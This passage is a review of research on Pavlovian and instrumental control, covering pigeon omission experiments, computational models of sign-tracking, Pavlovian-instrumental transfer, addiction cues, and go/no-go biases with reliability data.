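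The researchers then turn on a light elsewhere in the maze that used to accompany food and is visible from everywhere. Instrumental control favors steps toward the food, Pavlovian control favors steps toward the light, and ω again sets the mixture. When ω is small, the agent's routes hardly change. At intermediate values, the agent goes to the light from some starting squares but not from others. When ω is large, it goes to the light from almost anywhere. The researchers map the squares from which the agent will probably visit the light first and compare the edge of this region to the event horizon around a black hole. After reaching the light, the agent would presumably turn around and head for the food, so the light would only delay its meal.

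The simulated approach response is too clever because the researchers, for convenience, gave the agent the best route to the light, taking the fence into account. They mention an experiment in which the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler placed dogs behind a fence with food on the other side. When released far enough from the food, the dogs ran around the fence and ate, but when released close to the fence, they ran straight at the food and never got it. This suggests that the real Pavlovian response is to head directly for the object despite any obstacle, which would leave an animal worse off than the simulation implies.

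### The same goals, different actions

Dieters who eat a cream bun also seem to act against their own goals. One common explanation is that they discount the future too steeply. According to *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006), experiments on animals and people have repeatedly found that the value of a future reward falls along a hyperbola, roughly in inverse proportion to the delay. Suppose its value is the amount divided by one plus the delay in days. Then $50 now is worth 50 and $100 in three days is worth 25, so a person takes the $50. Ten days earlier, the same two rewards were worth about 4.5 and 7.1, so the person would have planned to wait for the $100. Under exponential discounting, where a reward loses the same fraction of its value for each day of delay, preferences never reverse like this.

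The economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue proposed instead that people have two systems with different goals. A deliberative system pursues both short-term and long-term goals, while an affective (emotional) system pursues only short-term ones. The deliberative system can override the affective one, but only through willpower, which takes effort.

Dayan and colleagues' account does not require such a difference in goals. It attributes the misbehavior to the few actions available to Pavlovian control, mainly approach and withdrawal. Approach looks short-sighted because it takes the animal toward whatever reward or signal is within reach. A person on the way to work might enter a bakery for this reason without valuing the bun more than the job. But the pull need not be short-range, since a strong enough light attracts the agent from the far side of the maze.

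The maze results fit both accounts, because an agent that wanted the light more than the food would take the same routes. The pigeon is better evidence, because pecking the penalized key brings no smaller, earlier meal and loses the one that was coming. However steeply a bird discounts the future, some grain in a few seconds is worth more than none, so impatience alone gives it no reason to peck. A short-sighted goal could explain the pecking only if pecking is itself a pleasure, which the omission experiments don't rule out. Dayan and colleagues don't claim to explain all impatience. People also discount hyperbolically in abstract decisions, where there is nothing to approach.

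The idea of adding Pavlovian value to instrumental advantages has spread to engineering, for instance in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026). But the 2006 version doesn't fully explain pigeons' behavior, because the modeler has to decide beforehand which action receives the bonus. Lesaint and colleagues ask what should happen when there are two or three keys. The model doesn't specify which pecks count as Pavlovian or whether they all get the same bonus. It also doesn't explain why birds prefer a key that lights up before food to one that is always lit.

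### A planner and a learner of feature values

Lesaint and colleagues' model attaches values to things instead. They first built it for rats, in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, and then applied it to pigeons with few changes. It has two parts, which both learn from every trial.

The planner learns what each action leads to and where the food is, then calculates each action's value, Q, by looking ahead. It calculates that going to the food tray is the quickest way to eat and that pecking the penalized key leads to nothing. The other part learns a value, V, for each feature of the box, such as the key light or the food tray. The light gains value if food follows while the bird is attending to it, and loses value if expected food fails to arrive. This part does not predict what any action will lead to.

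Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, write out how the model combines the two parts:

strength of an action = (1−ω)A + ωV

A is the action's advantage according to the planner, relative to the best action available, so A is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. V is the value of whatever the action is directed at. In the pigeon version, holding back gets no V because it isn't directed at anything. Here ω is the feature learner's share, and the feature learner plays the Pavlovian role.

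Suppose a sign tracker and a goal tracker have learned the same things about the key. In both birds, the planner's value is 0.8 for holding back and 0 for pecking, and the light has acquired a value of 0.5. The strength of holding back is then 0. For the sign tracker, with ω = 0.9, the strength of pecking is 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.37, so the bird usually pecks. For the goal tracker, with ω = 0.2, the strength of pecking is 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.54, so the bird usually holds back.

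Lesaint and colleagues used the weights of 0.9 and 0.2. Their simulated sign trackers kept losing nearly half of the 50 rewards in each session, while the goal trackers soon stopped pecking. As in the 2006 model, success strengthens the urge to peck, because the light gains value when the bird holds back and gets fed, and loses value when it pecks.

Because the model gives each object its own value, it needs no further rules to explain the experiments with several keys. The bird prefers the harmless key because food always follows it. The model includes the assumption that an always-lit key loses value between trials, when it is still present but no food comes. The food tray loses value in the same way, which is why a sign tracker goes to the light instead of waiting at the tray.

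The model matched general patterns. Lesaint and colleagues set its parameters by hand, and because it leaves out time, it cannot predict how quickly birds respond. They also acknowledge that no omission experiment requires a planner to explain its results, since an ordinary learner of action values would end up with the same preferences.

Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption about the time between trials in rats, in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*. If unrewarded visits to the food cup lower its value, shorter gaps between trials should leave the cup more attractive and produce more goal tracking. The researchers gave 7 rats gaps of about 60 seconds and 12 rats gaps of about 120 seconds. A lever appeared for eight seconds before each food pellet, and the rats did not need to touch it to get the food. Over ten days, the rats with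 long gaps favored the lever, while those with short gaps leaned slightly toward the food cup. The groups differed clearly on all four measures of this preference. The rats with long gaps also spent an average of 15.1 seconds in the empty cup between trials, compared with 6.8 seconds for those with short gaps.

This result supports the feature learner but provides little evidence about the planner. Cinotti and colleagues simulated each part alone and found that the gap affected only the feature learner, so a rat with no planner would show the same effect. Earlier studies had also already found weaker sign tracking with short gaps, so the prediction was not very risky. The timing of the rats' behavior did not fit the model. Rats with short gaps tended to visit the food cup as soon as the lever appeared and turn to the lever later, whereas a planner would go to the lever first and be at the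 cup when the food came.

### One learning rule for everything

In *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model*, Burgos (2015) doubts that Pavlovian and instrumental learning need separate rules. The model is a small network of artificial neurons in which a single rule changes every adjustable connection. A connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active and a reward signal, modeled on signals from dopamine neurons and the hippocampus, rises unexpectedly.

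The two kinds of behavior differ in their wiring. One output unit stands for a response the animal must make to earn a reward, such as touching a token. Another stands for an innate response to the reward itself, such as chewing. Food activates the chewing unit from the start through a fixed connection, which the touching unit lacks. Training then enables the surroundings and the token to activate both units.

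Burgos compared three networks that differed only in how the innate response affected the required one. Each network first received 100 pairings of its surroundings with a reward, then had 20 chances to earn the reward by making the required response.

| Effect of the innate response on the required one | Reward it stands for | Rewards earned |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibits it | Food | 15% |
| Excites it | Water | 60% |
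| None | A mate | 100% |

The innate response appeared in all three networks, but it did serious harm only where it inhibited the required response. Surprisingly, the excitatory connection was worse than no connection. In this model, connections to the same unit compete for a limited total strength, so the connection from the innate response left less for those carrying information about the token and the surroundings.

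Boakes and colleagues found in 1978 that rats delivered metal or nylon balls into a hole somewhat faster for water than for food. This agrees with the order of the first two rows, though the difference in rats was smaller. Nobody had tested the prediction about mates, and Burgos admits that a good reason for mating's particular wiring is "elusive". The percentages come from single runs that looked typical of 100 repetitions.

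The simulation resembles the Brelands' raccoon more than the pigeon, because the innate response interferes with earning food but never cancels the food. It does not reproduce the raccoon's gradual decline, however, because after 100 pairings the networks misbehaved from their first chance to earn a reward.

### What would separate the models

In all three models, an innate response can make a learner lose rewards, so another demonstration of persistent pecking would do little to distinguish between the models. Experiments that change one part of the process would be more useful.

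One possible test is to let pigeons eat their fill of one kind of grain and then show them the light without food, as in the devaluation experiments with mice. A planner would use the grain's lower value immediately, while stored action values, stored feature values and trained connections would all need new experience to change. If the model of Lesaint and colleagues is right, goal trackers should adjust much more than sign trackers. Cinotti and colleagues cite several rat studies with roughly this result and one that disputes it. The 2006 model, in its simple form with stored values, predicts no immediate adjustment in any bird.

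Closing the food tray between trials would test the feature learner on the omission schedule itself. Lesaint and colleagues predict that the tray would then keep its value and draw birds away from the penalized key. The 2006 model and the network don't include a tray, so neither predicts a change.

A drug that blocks dopamine could help test whether animals use one learning rule or two. In the network, the same dopamine-like signal trains the innate and the required response, so blocking it should prevent an animal from learning either. Lee and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which such a drug stopped rats from acquiring sign tracking but not goal tracking. This favors separate learning processes, but the rats received food whatever they did, so the experiments did not test whether they could learn to hold back to earn it. A decisive experiment would give the drug during omission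 training and then test the animals without it. If they had learned to hold back but had never become attracted to the light, a single learning rule would be hard to defend.

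## How do reward cues change unrelated actions?

The pigeon on an omission schedule pecks the light that predicts its grain, but a reward cue can also influence an unrelated action. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will press faster when it hears a sound that used to accompany food, even if it has never before heard that sound with the lever in reach. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-instrumental transfer (PIT), because what the animal learned about the cue carries over to an action it learned separately.

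The light makes the pigeon peck, a movement of fixed form. The sound instead changes how often the rat makes a movement it learned for its consequences, and a cue can have this effect on a lever press, a squeeze of the hand or a click of a mouse. Transfer tests also don't penalize the action, so they measure how strongly a cue affects an instrumental action but don't show whether the effect would persist if the action made the animal lose food.

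### Two levers and two foods

The clearest design comes from Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*. Each rat first learned to press two levers in separate sessions. For example, the left lever might earn food pellets and the right lever sugar water. By the end of this phase, about one press in ten earned a reward. In the second phase, the rat had no lever to press. Pellets arrived at unpredictable moments during a two-minute tone, and sugar water during two minutes of noise, whatever the rat did. In the third phase, the researchers gave the rat one lever at a time and played the sounds, but delivered no food.

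The tone made the rat press the left lever more than it did in silence, and the noise did the same for the right lever. Neither sound increased pressing on the other lever. Other rats had different pairings of levers, sounds and foods, so the result did not depend on particular properties of tones or pellets.

The difference in pressing between sounds must come from combining two things the rat already knew, that the tone meant pellets and that the left lever earned them. Before the test, the rat had never pressed a lever while the tone was playing, so it had never earned food by pressing in response to the tone. During the test, pressing earned nothing, so the rat could learn only that the lever had stopped working. That would reduce its pressing over time, but it would not make the rat press more during one sound than another.

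In a second experiment, Corbit and Balleine added clicks that predicted a third food, a salty carbohydrate solution that neither lever had earned. The clicks increased pressing on both levers. Campese and Laurent (2023), in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, distinguish two forms of the effect. In general transfer, a cue for one reward increases actions that earn other rewards. In specific transfer, a cue for a particular reward steers the animal toward the action that earns it and away from others.

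The noise signaled food just as the clicks did but did not speed up pressing for pellets, so specific transfer is more than general transfer directed at one lever. Corbit and Balleine suggest that a sound reminds the animal of a particular food, the food reminds it of the action that earned it, and that action then inhibits the others. On this account, the clicks work differently because no lever earns their food, so they have only the general energizing effect.

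### Separate circuits

Before these experiments, researchers disagreed about which part of the amygdala is needed for transfer. Some studies had found that damage to the basolateral amygdala abolished it. Others had found that this damage had no effect and that the central nucleus mattered instead. The first set of studies had used two actions and two foods, while the second had used one lever and one cue, so they had probably measured different forms of transfer. Corbit and Balleine tested this by damaging one region or the other before training and then measuring both forms in the same rats.

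| Rats | Did a sound favor the lever that earned the same food? | Did the clicks increase pressing? |
|---|---|---|
| No damage (12 rats) | Yes | Yes |
| Basolateral damage (10 rats) | No | Yes |
| Central nucleus damage (10 rats) | Yes | Not clearly |

Each kind of damage removed one form of transfer and spared the other, so neither form can be just a weaker version of the other. The first experiment fits this account less well. It used only the tone and the noise, and neither increased pressing in rats with basolateral damage, though both should have if those rats keep general transfer.

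Damage to the basolateral amygdala also disrupted the effect of outcome devaluation. After eating their fill of one food, these rats still pressed the levers for both foods about equally. But when the researchers offered them the foods directly, they ate less of the one they had just had, so they could still tell the two apart. They had trouble using what they knew about a particular food to choose an action.

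A similar disagreement had arisen over the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that links motivation to movement. One laboratory found that transfer depended on the core of the nucleus accumbens, and another found that transfer depended on the shell. Corbit and Balleine reported in 2011 that both were right, because general transfer needs the core and specific transfer needs the shell. The review *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals* describes the same division and adds that general transfer depends on dopamine reaching the nucleus accumbens.

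### Cues for danger

A cue for something bad usually reduces reward seeking, an effect called conditioned suppression. Campese, Gonzaga and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*, paired a tone with a foot shock and later played it while rats were licking for sugar water. The tone made them lick less. Damage to either the lateral or the central amygdala weakened this suppression. Damage to the lateral part on one side of the brain and the central part on the other, which leaves one of each intact but disconnects them, also weakened it. Damage to both parts on the same side, which leaves the pathway on the other side intact, had less effect, so the two parts seem to work in sequence.

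Suppression is hard to interpret by itself because the tone also makes rats freeze, and a frozen rat can't lick. The tone might reduce the rat's interest in sugar water, or it might only trigger a Pavlovian response that gets in the way. Avoidance tasks help distinguish these possibilities because freezing would slow the instrumental action, so any increase must have another source. Rats learn to avoid shocks by crossing to the other side of a box. A tone separately paired with shock then makes them cross more. Campese, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Lesions of lateral or central amygdala abolish aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in rats*, found that this effect also needs both the lateral and central amygdala. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, confirmed the role of the central nucleus, which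 is better known for its part in freezing. A threat cue can therefore suppress one learned action and increase another, depending on the action's purpose.

### Handgrips and mushrooms

*Human Pavlovian–Instrumental Transfer* (Talmi, Seymour and colleagues, 2008) adapted the rat experiment for people, with money as the reward. Participants squeezed a handgrip to win 20-pence coins. A squeeze won a coin only if it fell within one of two hidden one-second windows in each 12-second block. In a separate task, one colored pattern and musical note accompanied coins, and another pattern and note accompanied none. Participants pressed a key with the other hand to reveal each coin, knowing this did not affect what they won. In the final phase, squeezing no longer won coins, and the patterns and notes appeared in the background.

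The first experiment had 16 participants, who squeezed more often with the coin cue than with the no-coin cue or a neutral one. They did not squeeze harder, though the instructions and an on-screen gauge had discouraged them from varying their force. The effect was weaker in a second group of 17, who did the task in a brain scanner, and appeared only in the first four of six rounds. In that group, activity in the nucleus accumbens rose and fell with the rate of squeezing while the coin cue was on. People who showed more transfer also had a stronger amygdala response to the cue. Because the task used only one kind of reward, it could not separate general from specific transfer. Specific transfer can be very strong in people when there are two rewards. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and cue-guided behavior in humans*, participants made the response that matched the cue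 8.28 times on average, and the other response 2.25 times.

In all these experiments with reward cues, the instrumental action brought a reward closer. In *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011) tested whether a reward cue energizes any rewarded action or only approach. Their 46 participants sorted pictures of mushrooms. In one part, they could collect a mushroom by moving the cursor onto it. In the other, they could discard it by moving away and clicking on an empty box or by releasing the mouse button. In each part, doing nothing was the right choice for half the mushrooms. A right choice usually or always won 20 cents, so collecting, discarding and doing nothing were equally profitable.

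Participants also watched abstract patterns, each paired with a gain or loss of €1 or 10 cents, or with nothing. The patterns then filled the background while people sorted mushrooms without seeing the results. Patterns paired with gains made people collect more and discard less, while patterns paired with losses did the reverse. The effect on collecting appeared in 45 of the 46 people and the effect on discarding in 30. A general energizing effect cannot explain this, because the gain patterns reduced discarding, which people had learned to do for money.

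Huys and colleagues explained the choices with a model that adds the influence of the cue to the learned preference, much as Dayan and colleagues' model adds an urge to peck. In simplified form,

p(act) = σ(m + c)

where m is the learned preference for acting over doing nothing and c is the push from the background. For someone with no preference (m = 0), a push of c = 1 raises the probability of acting from 0.50 to 0.73. For someone with a strong preference (m = 2), the same push only raises it from 0.88 to 0.95. Cues should therefore matter most when people have little reason to choose one action over the other, and the researchers deliberately kept the training short so that preferences would stay weak.

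The result could also reflect deliberate choice. Nobody told participants whether the backgrounds counted toward their winnings. Anyone who assumed that collecting a mushroom also collected the background would want to collect on winning backgrounds and discard on losing ones, which is what people did. Huys and colleagues told participants to carry on with the task as before, but did not measure what participants believed about the backgrounds.

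Later evidence from threat cues only partly agrees. In *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer after human threat conditioning*, a threat cue moderately increased the rate of withdrawal responses in 21 people but did not affect approach. *Triggering Avoidance* found that cues for particular unpleasant events shifted which response people chose, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The cues did not affect how hard people gripped.

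### Is transfer automatic?

Many researchers think transfer is automatic, meaning that a cue triggers an action whether or not the person currently wants its outcome. The evidence comes mostly from outcome devaluation experiments. In *Working for food you don't desire. Cues interfere with goal-directed food-seeking* (2014), participants learned to press one key for chocolate and another for popcorn, then ate their fill of one of them. Without cues, they pressed less for the food they had just eaten. But a cue for either food still shifted their presses toward that food, even when they had eaten their fill of it.

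Verhoeven, Watson and de Wit (2018) found a similar result with health warnings in *Failing to pay heed to health warnings in a food-associated environment*. Warnings about one food shifted people's choices toward the food they saw as healthier, but only when no food cue was present. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes a similar effect in rats, from an experiment by Holland. He paired a food with a toxin, which made the rats averse to it. They worked less for that food overall, but its cue increased their efforts to get it as much as before.

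The rival view is that people treat the cue as information. If a picture of chocolate appears, they may infer that the chocolate key is currently the one that will be rewarded. *The three principles of action* (2013) likewise ties transfer closely to goal-directed behavior. Seabrooke and colleagues tested the role of belief by telling participants that each cue showed which action would *not* be rewarded. According to the 2019 review, people then favored the opposite action, which a simple link from cue to food to action would not produce.

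Inference could still explain the devaluation results, even though a person who is full of chocolate has little reason to work for more. A person reasoning from the cue should consider how likely each key is to deliver food as well as how good the food is. Suppose popcorn is now worth 1 and chocolate only 0.4, and the chocolate cue convinces someone that the chocolate key will deliver with probability 0.9 and the popcorn key with probability 0.1. The chocolate key is then worth 0.36 and the popcorn key 0.1, so pressing for the less wanted food is sensible. If chocolate becomes worthless, its key is worth 0 and the popcorn key is the better choice.

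A reward cue can stop increasing work for an outcome once that outcome becomes worthless. Allman and colleagues had people earn two invented currencies, then canceled the value of one. The cue for that currency no longer increased how much people worked for it. Eder and Dignath spoiled lemonade by adding something that tasted bad. When people had to drink what they earned straight after each block, the cue for the spoiled lemonade stopped having any effect.

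Other results fit the inference view less well. When Eder and Dignath doubled the value of a currency, the effect of its cue did not increase, although people who already follow a cue most of the time have little room to follow it more. In another version of the lemonade experiment, participants took their bottles away instead of drinking at once. The cue for the spoiled drink lost its effect in the first block but regained it in the second, though the lemonade was no better. According to the review, the cue triggers a habit-like tendency, which people suppress when the outcome is bad enough to be worth the effort.

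Seabrooke and colleagues' follow-up experiment gives the best reason to think both processes exist. When participants had to do a demanding mental task during the test, the reversed effect, which depended on remembering the instruction, disappeared, but the ordinary effect survived. Choosing the action that matches a cue evidently takes little thought, whether people do it by association or by a very simple rule.

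The findings in rats have also become less clear. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* reports that letting rats eat their fill of a food weakens specific transfer for it. This counts against the automatic view. It also counts against the proposal that only a severe loss of value can weaken the effect, since a full rat will want the food again later.

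Participants' reports of awareness are weaker evidence. Talmi and colleagues asked participants afterwards how the background sounds and images had affected them. In the first experiment, nine people said the cues had influenced them in the expected direction, and only those nine showed transfer. They may have squeezed more because they had worked out what the coin cue meant, or they may simply have noticed themselves squeezing more. We cannot tell which, because they were asked only at the end of the experiment.

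### Drug cues and relapse

Talmi and colleagues note that transfer has been especially influential in addiction research as an explanation for why people who have stopped taking a drug relapse when they encounter something associated with it. A bar sign might affect a former drinker as the tone affects the rat. The introduction to *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (December 2025) describes drug seeking as often automatic and possible without conscious craving.

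Animals work harder for alcohol when they encounter cues for it. *When cues take the wheel*, a review from April 2026, describes experiments in which such cues increased lever pressing for alcohol even when pressing produced no reward, and interprets this mainly as specific transfer. Work described in *Changes in Dopamine Transmission in the Nucleus Accumbens Shell and Core* suggests general transfer instead. Cues for alcohol increased pressing for both alcohol and sugar water, while cues for sugar water increased pressing only for sugar water. Inactivating the accumbens core disrupted the effect of the alcohol cues, and inactivating the shell disrupted the effect of the sugar cues, as expected if alcohol cues work through general transfer.

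The distinction matters because most studies of people with addictions have measured specific transfer. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, a review from February 2026, reports that a recent meta-analysis found no significant difference in specific transfer between people with substance use disorders and healthy controls, although the average was slightly higher in those with a disorder. The review regards specific transfer as largely goal-directed, so even a clear increase would not have supported the theory that addiction is a habit.

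A person with ordinary susceptibility to cues could still relapse if drug cues are everywhere and the drug is the strongest reward they know. The meta-analytic result leaves open whether general transfer is stronger in addiction. The alcohol experiments with rats give a reason to test this.

Places associated with a drug may also weaken control over habits. Balleine describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food in a place where they had previously received a drug. They kept pressing even when the lever began to bring something unpleasant. Goal-directed control depends on the dorsomedial striatum, and a treatment that restored the balance of activity between two types of neuron in this region let the rats cut back as much in the drug-associated place as they did elsewhere.

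## Why is it hard to wait for a gain or act to avoid a loss?

In a transfer experiment, people learn what a cue predicts and what an action leads to in separate sessions. Outside the laboratory, people often have to respond to the same thing that signals a possible gain or loss, and sometimes the right response is to do nothing. Psychologists study this with go/no-go tasks, in which people should act when they see some pictures ("go") and hold back when they see others ("no-go").

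Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, used four abstract pictures that combined two possible stakes with two correct responses:

- go to win: press a key to gain £1
- no-go to win: hold back to gain £1
- go to avoid loss: press a key to avoid losing £1
- no-go to avoid loss: hold back to avoid losing £1

People saw a picture for one second and, after a short pause, a circle on the left or right of the screen. To act, they had to press the key on the circle's side within a second. The right choice brought the better outcome on 80% of trials, and the wrong choice on 20%. In an earlier version from 2011, the researchers told people what each picture required, and the prospect of punishment still interfered with acting. In this version, 47 adults saw each picture 60 times and had to learn what it required by trial and error.

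Overall, the participants learned about equally well from gains and losses. But they were better at pressing to win than to avoid a loss, and the reverse was true of holding back. Only 26 met the study's standard for learning all four conditions, which included at least 80% correct choices in the second half. Two others got more than 80% right for three of the pictures but hardly ever held back to win.

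Two later experiments report accuracy for each condition, where guessing would give 50%. De Berker, Tirole and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act*, used the task to study stress. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Pavlovian Bias in Smoking Cessation Success and Neurocognitive Alterations*, gave it to 86 smokers before treatment, with a moderately painful electric shock as the possible punishment.

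| Condition | Pavlovian tendency | Stress experiment | Smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | To press, which helps | 88% | 80% |
| No-go to win | To press, which hinders | 58% | 66% |
| Go to avoid loss | To hold back, which hinders | 77% | 61% |
| No-go to avoid loss | To hold back, which helps | 78% | 75% |

Pavlovian and instrumental control conflict in the two middle rows. People in the stress experiment did 15 percentage points worse on average in these conditions than in the other two, and the smokers did 14 points worse.

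In the stress experiment, however, accuracy was almost the same in the two loss conditions, probably because people also have a general readiness to press, whatever is at stake. Participants were 14 points better at pressing than at holding back. This readiness offset the Pavlovian tendency to hold back when they faced a loss, and added to the Pavlovian tendency to press when they could win. The smokers had no such preference for pressing, so the Pavlovian effect is visible in both their win and loss results.

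### A push at the moment of choice

Guitart-Masip and colleagues explained the pattern with a response bias, which changes what people do without changing what they have learned about each action. Their model gives each response a weight:

- weight of pressing = Q(press) + b + πV
- weight of holding back = Q(hold back)

As in Dayan and colleagues' model of the pigeon, Q is an action's learned value and V is the average outcome whatever the choice, so V is positive for win pictures and negative for loss pictures. The constant b is the general readiness to press, and π sets how strongly V raises or lowers the tendency to press. π is similar to the Pavlovian weight ω, but increasing it does not reduce the contribution of the learned values. Softmax then turns the difference between the action weights into a probability, apart from a small chance of a random response.

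Suppose that £1 counts as 4 units, π is 0.5 and b is 0. For a win picture, the right action is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the wrong one 0.8. For a loss picture, the right action is worth −0.8 and the wrong one −3.2. The right action is therefore better by 2.4 in all four conditions, and a person with no bias would choose it with probability σ(2.4), or 0.92.

After a long run of correct choices in the no-go-to-win condition, V is close to 3.2, so the push toward pressing is 1.6. This reduces the preference for holding back to 0.8, and the person holds back with probability 0.69. After a similar run in the go-to-avoid-loss condition, V is about −0.8, because the person has usually escaped the loss. The push against pressing is 0.4, and the person presses with probability 0.88. In this model, success makes it harder to wait for a gain, as it does for the pigeon, but easier to act to avoid a loss.

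This model gave the best balance of fit and simplicity of the six that Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared. It predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 people better than chance. But none of the six allowed people to learn differently from actions and inactions, so the comparison could not rule out that explanation.

### Faulty credit and blame

The rival account is a learning bias. People may give an action too much credit when a reward follows it, and give inaction too little blame when a punishment follows it. Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, express this by letting the learning rate ε depend on what has just happened:

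- after pressing and winning: ε + k
- after holding back and losing: ε − k
- after anything else: ε

The full model also keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1. If the base learning rate ε is 0.2 and k is 0.1, a win after a press moves the value of pressing 30% of the way toward the reward instead of 20%. A loss after holding back moves the value of holding back only 10% of the way toward the loss. A person who should press to avoid a loss is therefore slow to learn that holding back leads to losses. A person who should hold back to win sometimes presses by mistake, wins by chance, and then overvalues pressing.

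These errors do not disappear with practice. If £1 now counts as 1, the estimated value of wrongly pressing for a gain settles at about 0.27 instead of the correct 0.20, and that of wrongly holding back when facing a loss settles at about −0.67 instead of −0.80. A learning bias makes people's estimates wrong, whereas under a response bias they can know exactly how good each action is and still choose the worse one.

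The original task is poor at separating these accounts because the circle shows people which key to press, and they almost never press the other one. Some researchers therefore use a version in which people must learn whether to press left, press right or do nothing for each picture. *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* describes one with eight pictures, each shown 40 times in a frame whose color indicates whether people are playing to win or to avoid punishment. A general push toward action should make people press more for win pictures without helping them find the correct key. If rewards give extra credit to the particular press that earned them, people should also get better at choosing between left and right.

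According to Vahedi and colleagues, Swart and colleagues' 2017 work with this version supported a combination of both biases. De Boer and colleagues attributed the whole effect to biased learning.

Vahedi and colleagues also expected to find a learning bias. They thought slower feedback might weaken the effect, since people seem to rely more on explicit memory when they learn the result of a choice several seconds later. In their study, 28 people got feedback half a second after confirming each choice, and another 28 got it after 6.5 seconds. Both groups showed the usual pattern and did not differ significantly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect of the delay.

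The best of the nine models had a response bias and no learning bias. It beat the runner-up, which had only a learning bias, by an average of just 2.55 points per person on a measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. That lead added up over 56 people, but the learning-bias model fitted some of them better. Recordings of brain activity also showed no clear sign that people processed feedback differently after acting than after holding back in the way a learning bias requires.

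People's choices after feedback were harder to interpret. After a win, they were more likely to repeat their choice if they had pressed than if they had not, as a learning bias predicts. The same was true after a loss, although a learning bias should make people slow to give up inaction that has failed. A general readiness to press could produce both results.

The choice of task may explain part of the disagreement, since Vahedi and colleagues used the original version and most of the studies that found a learning bias used left and right presses. It can't explain all of it, because de Boer and colleagues also used the original version. A better argument against a purely learning-based account comes from an experiment in which people learned by watching someone else. They showed the same pattern, even though they had made no choices of their own during learning that they could link to rewards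 or losses. A response bias probably accounts for most of the effect in the original task, with a learning bias contributing in some people.

### Money now and money later

Dayan and colleagues suggested that Pavlovian approach could help explain impatience. Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024), in *Pavlovian impatience*, tested a version of this idea by replacing gains and losses with immediate and delayed gains. They first offered each person a series of choices to find how much money today the person valued the same as €28 in 120 days. The average was about €13.

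People then played a game in which they had 0.6 seconds to collect a gem or leave it. A colored edge showed whether the right choice would usually earn the immediate or the delayed reward, and people had to learn which gems to collect. A lottery at the end gave them a chance to actually receive one of these rewards.

The 184 participants collected more gems when the reward was immediate, which lost them rewards on trials where they should have left the gem. As with the pigeon, ordinary impatience doesn't explain this mistake, because holding back gave them the best chance of getting the immediate money. The difference was small, at 4 percentage points, compared with a median difference of 13 points between reward and punishment in nine earlier studies.

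In *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population*, Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 389 people and found an effect of almost the same size. In each experiment, only the response-bias model both reproduced people's choices well and had settings that the researchers could reliably recover from simulated data.

The immediate reward may have been worth more to people while they were playing. When the 2024 participants rated each reward separately, they gave the immediate one an average of 74 out of 100 and the delayed one 57, although they had treated the two as equal when choosing between them. The effect was stronger in people with a larger gap between their ratings. In the larger experiment, this relationship was in the same direction but was not significant.

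The largest group showed the effect, collecting more gems for immediate money, but many people showed no difference or the reverse. In the 2024 experiment, no single model best described more than 24% of participants, and models without Pavlovian influence tended to fit those who showed no effect.

Some of these exceptions must be due to chance. Each person made about 100 choices for each kind of reward, so random variation alone would typically shift an individual's difference by five or six points, more than the average effect. But in the 2025 experiment, the measure of the bias was highly reliable within the session, which suggests that people also really differed.

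### Does the task measure a lasting trait?

If the bias is a stable trait, people who show a strong bias today should show a strong one again in a few weeks. Researchers measure this with test-retest reliability, often as the correlation between scores from two sessions. A value of 1 means people keep the same rank order, 0 means scores in one session don't predict scores in the other, and 0.7 is a common minimum for comparing individuals.

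Earlier estimates of the go/no-go task's reliability were far lower. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) lists three studies. In one, the Pavlovian bias estimated from a model had a reliability of 0.10 over 6 to 18 months. In another, its reliability was 0.25 over two weeks, though that of a simple difference in accuracy reached 0.40.

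Zorowitz and colleagues turned the task into a game in which robots travel along a conveyor belt and the player decides which types to repair. In their first experiment, 103 people saw each of eight robot types 30 times, and the researchers invited them back after 3, 14 and 28 days. Players chose correctly 85% of the time in the first session and were close to perfect afterwards, which left little Pavlovian bias to measure.

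In the first experiment, each half of the game contained one robot of each of the four kinds, so some players worked out that if one reward robot needed repair, the other did not. The second experiment, with 110 new people, prevented this by using 24 types of robot in small groups that did not always contain all four kinds. Each type was shown only 8 to 12 times. Players had slightly less time to respond, and blue now always signaled reward and red punishment.

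| Measure | Reliability in the first experiment | Reliability in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to press for reward robots | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Tendency to press for punishment robots | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Speed of learning from rewards | 0.40 | 0.85 |

People still improved a little with practice, but their Pavlovian bias remained clearly visible in all three sessions.

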